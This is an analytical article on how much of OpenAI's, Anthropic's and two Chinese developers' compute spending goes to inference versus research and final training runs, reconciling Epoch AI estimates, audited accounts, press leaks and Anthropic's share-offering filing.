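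The $5 billion depends partly on a guess about how many years OpenAI spread a research cost over. The documents gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, training and research compute together come to $6 billion and the inference share falls to 23 percent. The documents also contained projections for the last three months of 2024.

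The estimate presumably leaves out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, under license, for its Copilot assistant and cloud customers. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that counting it would add about 25 percent to OpenAI's total compute, and at most 50 percent. Because all of the added compute is inference, a 25 percent addition would raise the 2024 inference share from 26 to 41 percent. The 26 percent figure describes OpenAI as a company, so the 41 percent figure is better for a question about its models.

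### Final training runs

Epoch AI also estimated that about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that. Epoch AI thinks its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run near the middle of those ranges, with 65,000 chips for 125 days at $2, would cost $390 million. The rest of the research compute went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

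Counting only final runs as training would give inference a 78 percent share for 2024, three times its share of all compute spending.

One company's spending in one year is weak evidence for a general pattern. Denain and Wu (2026) added two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Both companies disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of each final training run from the number of operations it required, the speed of the chips and their rental price. Denain and Wu compared a year of spending with the cost of the final runs for models released in a year that started one quarter later, because companies pay for a model's development some months before its release.

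| Company | Research compute in a year | Final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Leaving Hailuo out of the final runs lowers the figure to 12.2 percent, which is too low because the research total still includes work on Hailuo. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively less on experiments, since they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax's spending fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't.

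The percentages are shares of spending. Final training runs probably make up a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often when jobs fail or wait for one another.

### OpenAI's audited accounts

In June 2026, Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. He had obtained the figures through a leak, and the Financial Times had verified them.

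| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver its product, which for OpenAI is largely inference. If all of it were inference, and all research and development spending were compute, the inference share would be 25 percent in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025. But research and development also includes researchers' pay, so this method understates the share.

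The accounts also list what OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud provider. In 2025, that included $10.59 billion for research and development, which Zitron believes was most likely the cost of training models. Counting only this amount as research compute raises the 2025 inference share to 41 percent. This method could overstate the inference share, because it leaves out any research that OpenAI ran on other companies' clouds.

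Cost of revenue is also an imprecise measure of inference, because it may include spending on things other than compute and may leave out inference for people who use ChatGPT for free.

**Microsoft's share of revenue.** OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, which would be $2.6 billion for 2025. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) note in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that such payments belong in cost of revenue under the usual accounting rules. If OpenAI follows those rules, $2.6 billion of its $7.5 billion cost of revenue was not spent on running models.

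According to TechSpot, ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, but only about 50 million subscribe. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report by The Information that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion on paying users. That leaves roughly $4 billion for free users. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI counts this cost as sales and marketing, since free access is its main form of advertising.

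Their evidence is two press reports that conflict. One put sales and marketing at $300 million for 2024. The other put it at $2 billion for the first half of 2025, which it called nearly double the amount for all of 2024. Both can be right only if the second report used a wider definition. The audited accounts, published later, support this reading. They give $1.11 billion for 2024, and $2 billion is nearly double that.

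Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* treats cost of revenue as covering free users too, and concludes that OpenAI earns far more from ChatGPT than it spends on serving it. That reading is hard to reconcile with the reported inference bill of over $8 billion, which exceeds the entire $7.5 billion cost of revenue. The smaller figures fit that total better. The $4.5 billion for paying users and $2.6 billion for Microsoft add up to $7.1 billion, which leaves $0.4 billion for costs such as customer support.

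The two corrections pull in opposite directions:

| 2025 cost of revenue | Inference | Share if all research spending is compute | Share if only the Microsoft part is |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the accounts | $7.5 billion | 28% | 41% |
| Without Microsoft's revenue share | $4.9 billion | 20% | 32% |
| With free users added | $11.5 billion | 37% | 52% |
| With both corrections | $8.9 billion | 32% | 46% |

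The 20 percent rate is uncertain. According to leaked figures in Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, published before the audited figures, OpenAI paid Microsoft $455 million in revenue share for the first half of 2025. That is about 11 percent of the $4.3 billion in revenue that the press reported for those months. At that rate, both figures in the bottom row would be about three points higher.

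### Why Epoch AI puts the 2025 split near half

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) stated that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was "divided roughly evenly" between research and inference, based on reported figures, and that research had a larger share in 2024. In the figures that Sevilla and colleagues collected, research compute was $8.3 billion, also about the same as the reported inference bill.

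Most of the gap between 28 percent and half comes from counting staff pay and other non-compute costs as research, which makes inference's share look smaller than it is. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $4.6 billion on staff, $1 billion on data and $0.4 billion on offices and administration. Adding free users and removing Microsoft's revenue share accounts for a few more percentage points.

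Microsoft alone received $10.59 billion from OpenAI for research and development, still over $2 billion more than Sevilla and colleagues' figure of $8.3 billion for research compute from all suppliers ($8.9 billion with networking and similar costs). OpenAI's total cloud bill was reportedly $16 billion. If all of the Microsoft research money went to research compute, only $5.4 billion of that total, or 34 percent, is left for inference. An inference bill of $8 billion is possible only if at least $2.6 billion of the Microsoft research money went to something else, or if the total was well above $16 billion. A much higher total seems unlikely, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that compute spending for 2026 would be $50 billion, which Epoch AI describes as three times the 2025 amount.

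OpenAI may count some of its free users' inference as research and development. Only $0.53 billion of its sales and marketing spending went to Microsoft, so if the $4 billion spent on free users' inference was all under sales and marketing, most of it must have gone to other clouds. But Microsoft received $17.2 billion in all. Subtracting a 20 percent revenue share leaves $14.6 billion, which is nearly the whole reported cloud bill and leaves little for other clouds. If $3.5 billion of the research money paid to Microsoft was for free users' inference, the inference share would be 56 percent instead of 46.

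Zitron's earlier leak also suggests that some inference was recorded outside cost of revenue. It shows OpenAI spending $8.67 billion on inference with Microsoft in the first nine months of 2025, whereas the audited accounts show $6.05 billion going to Microsoft as cost of revenue in the whole year. If both leaks are right, at least $2 billion of that inference was recorded as research and development. It may not have been for users, because rollouts and internal agents also run on trained models. The earlier leak deserves less weight because Zitron said he had discussed it with a Financial Times journalist but did not say the newspaper had verified it.

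The evidence for 2025 therefore supports a share somewhere between a third and a little over a half, with Epoch AI's estimate of half towards the top of the range. The size of the rise from 2024 is less clear. Epoch AI's numbers imply a jump from 26 percent to about 50 percent, but the audited accounts suggest a smaller change. For 2024, the correction for Microsoft removes about $0.7 billion from cost of revenue. The correction for free users adds back about $0.8 billion, if the gap between the two sales and marketing figures measures the cost of free users. Inference then rises from 26 percent of combined spending on inference and research and development in 2024 to 32 percent in 2025. Both percentages are lowered by the research pay included in that total, so the six-point rise is more informative than the levels.

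OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Inference could grow very quickly while its share of compute changed only modestly, because research was growing nearly as fast.

### Anthropic's filing

The newest evidence comes from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

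The $8.945 billion expense line covers compute for every purpose. Anthropic wrote that it needs "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" its models (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Treating the whole amount as the cost of serving Claude would overstate that cost at least threefold.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue |
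|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | $0.04 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.16 billion |
| First nine months of 2025 | $4.38 billion | $2.55 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.86 billion | $16.96 billion |

The 2023 spending figure comes from *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), and the revenue for that year comes from *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026). The nine-month and third-quarter figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, which uses an amended filing of 2 November. For 2024, Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's, which would put it between $2 billion and $3 billion. The reported ratio was the same in 2025. Applying it to OpenAI's $16 billion gives about $6.5 billion for the year, which is consistent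 with the $4.38 billion for the first nine months.

Anthropic is a good test of whether rapid growth in use raises the inference share. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, yet serving customers still took less than a third of its compute spending. Even if only half of that compute spending went to research, the research half would be $4.5 billion, nearly twice the company's total compute spending in the first half of 2025. Revenue can also grow faster than inference if customers pay more for each unit of compute. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

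Free users explain much of the gap between OpenAI's inference share of a half and Anthropic's of a third. OpenAI spent nearly half of its inference money on free users, whereas Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and developers who pay for what they use. If OpenAI had served only its paying users in 2025, with the same research compute, its inference share would have been 35 percent, based on Sevilla and colleagues' figures.

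Anthropic's inference share also leaves out some of the inference run on its models. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and Epoch AI guesses that counting the compute behind those services would add roughly 25 percent to Anthropic's total compute, as with OpenAI. That would raise an inference share of one third to 47 percent.

Differences in compute prices can also distort these shares. Anthropic attributed a lower margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute rented at higher prices. If a company rents expensive short-term compute to meet customer demand and trains on cheaper long-term contracts, inference will make up a larger share of its spending than of its chip time.

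### The laboratories' part of the world's AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of one Nvidia H100. OpenAI had about 1.7 million of these. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million, but new chips take months to install. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million were in operation, and if it takes two, 12 million were.

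| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million chips, or 38 percent of the world total if 16 million were in operation. Epoch AI thinks the five together probably had less than half of the world total.

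The split between training and inference at these laboratories is therefore a poor guide to the split worldwide. If they used 40 percent of all AI compute and devoted 40 percent of that to inference, their inference would be 16 percent of the world's AI compute. The world's inference share could then be anywhere from 16 to 76 percent, depending on how everyone else used their compute. Everyone else includes smaller developers, companies that run openly available models, and the recommendation systems at Google and Meta. Outside analysts estimated that recommendation still took about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. Google had expected to give around half of its computing capacity that year to its cloud business, which runs Gemini for companies and also rents chips to customers who may use them for training or inference.
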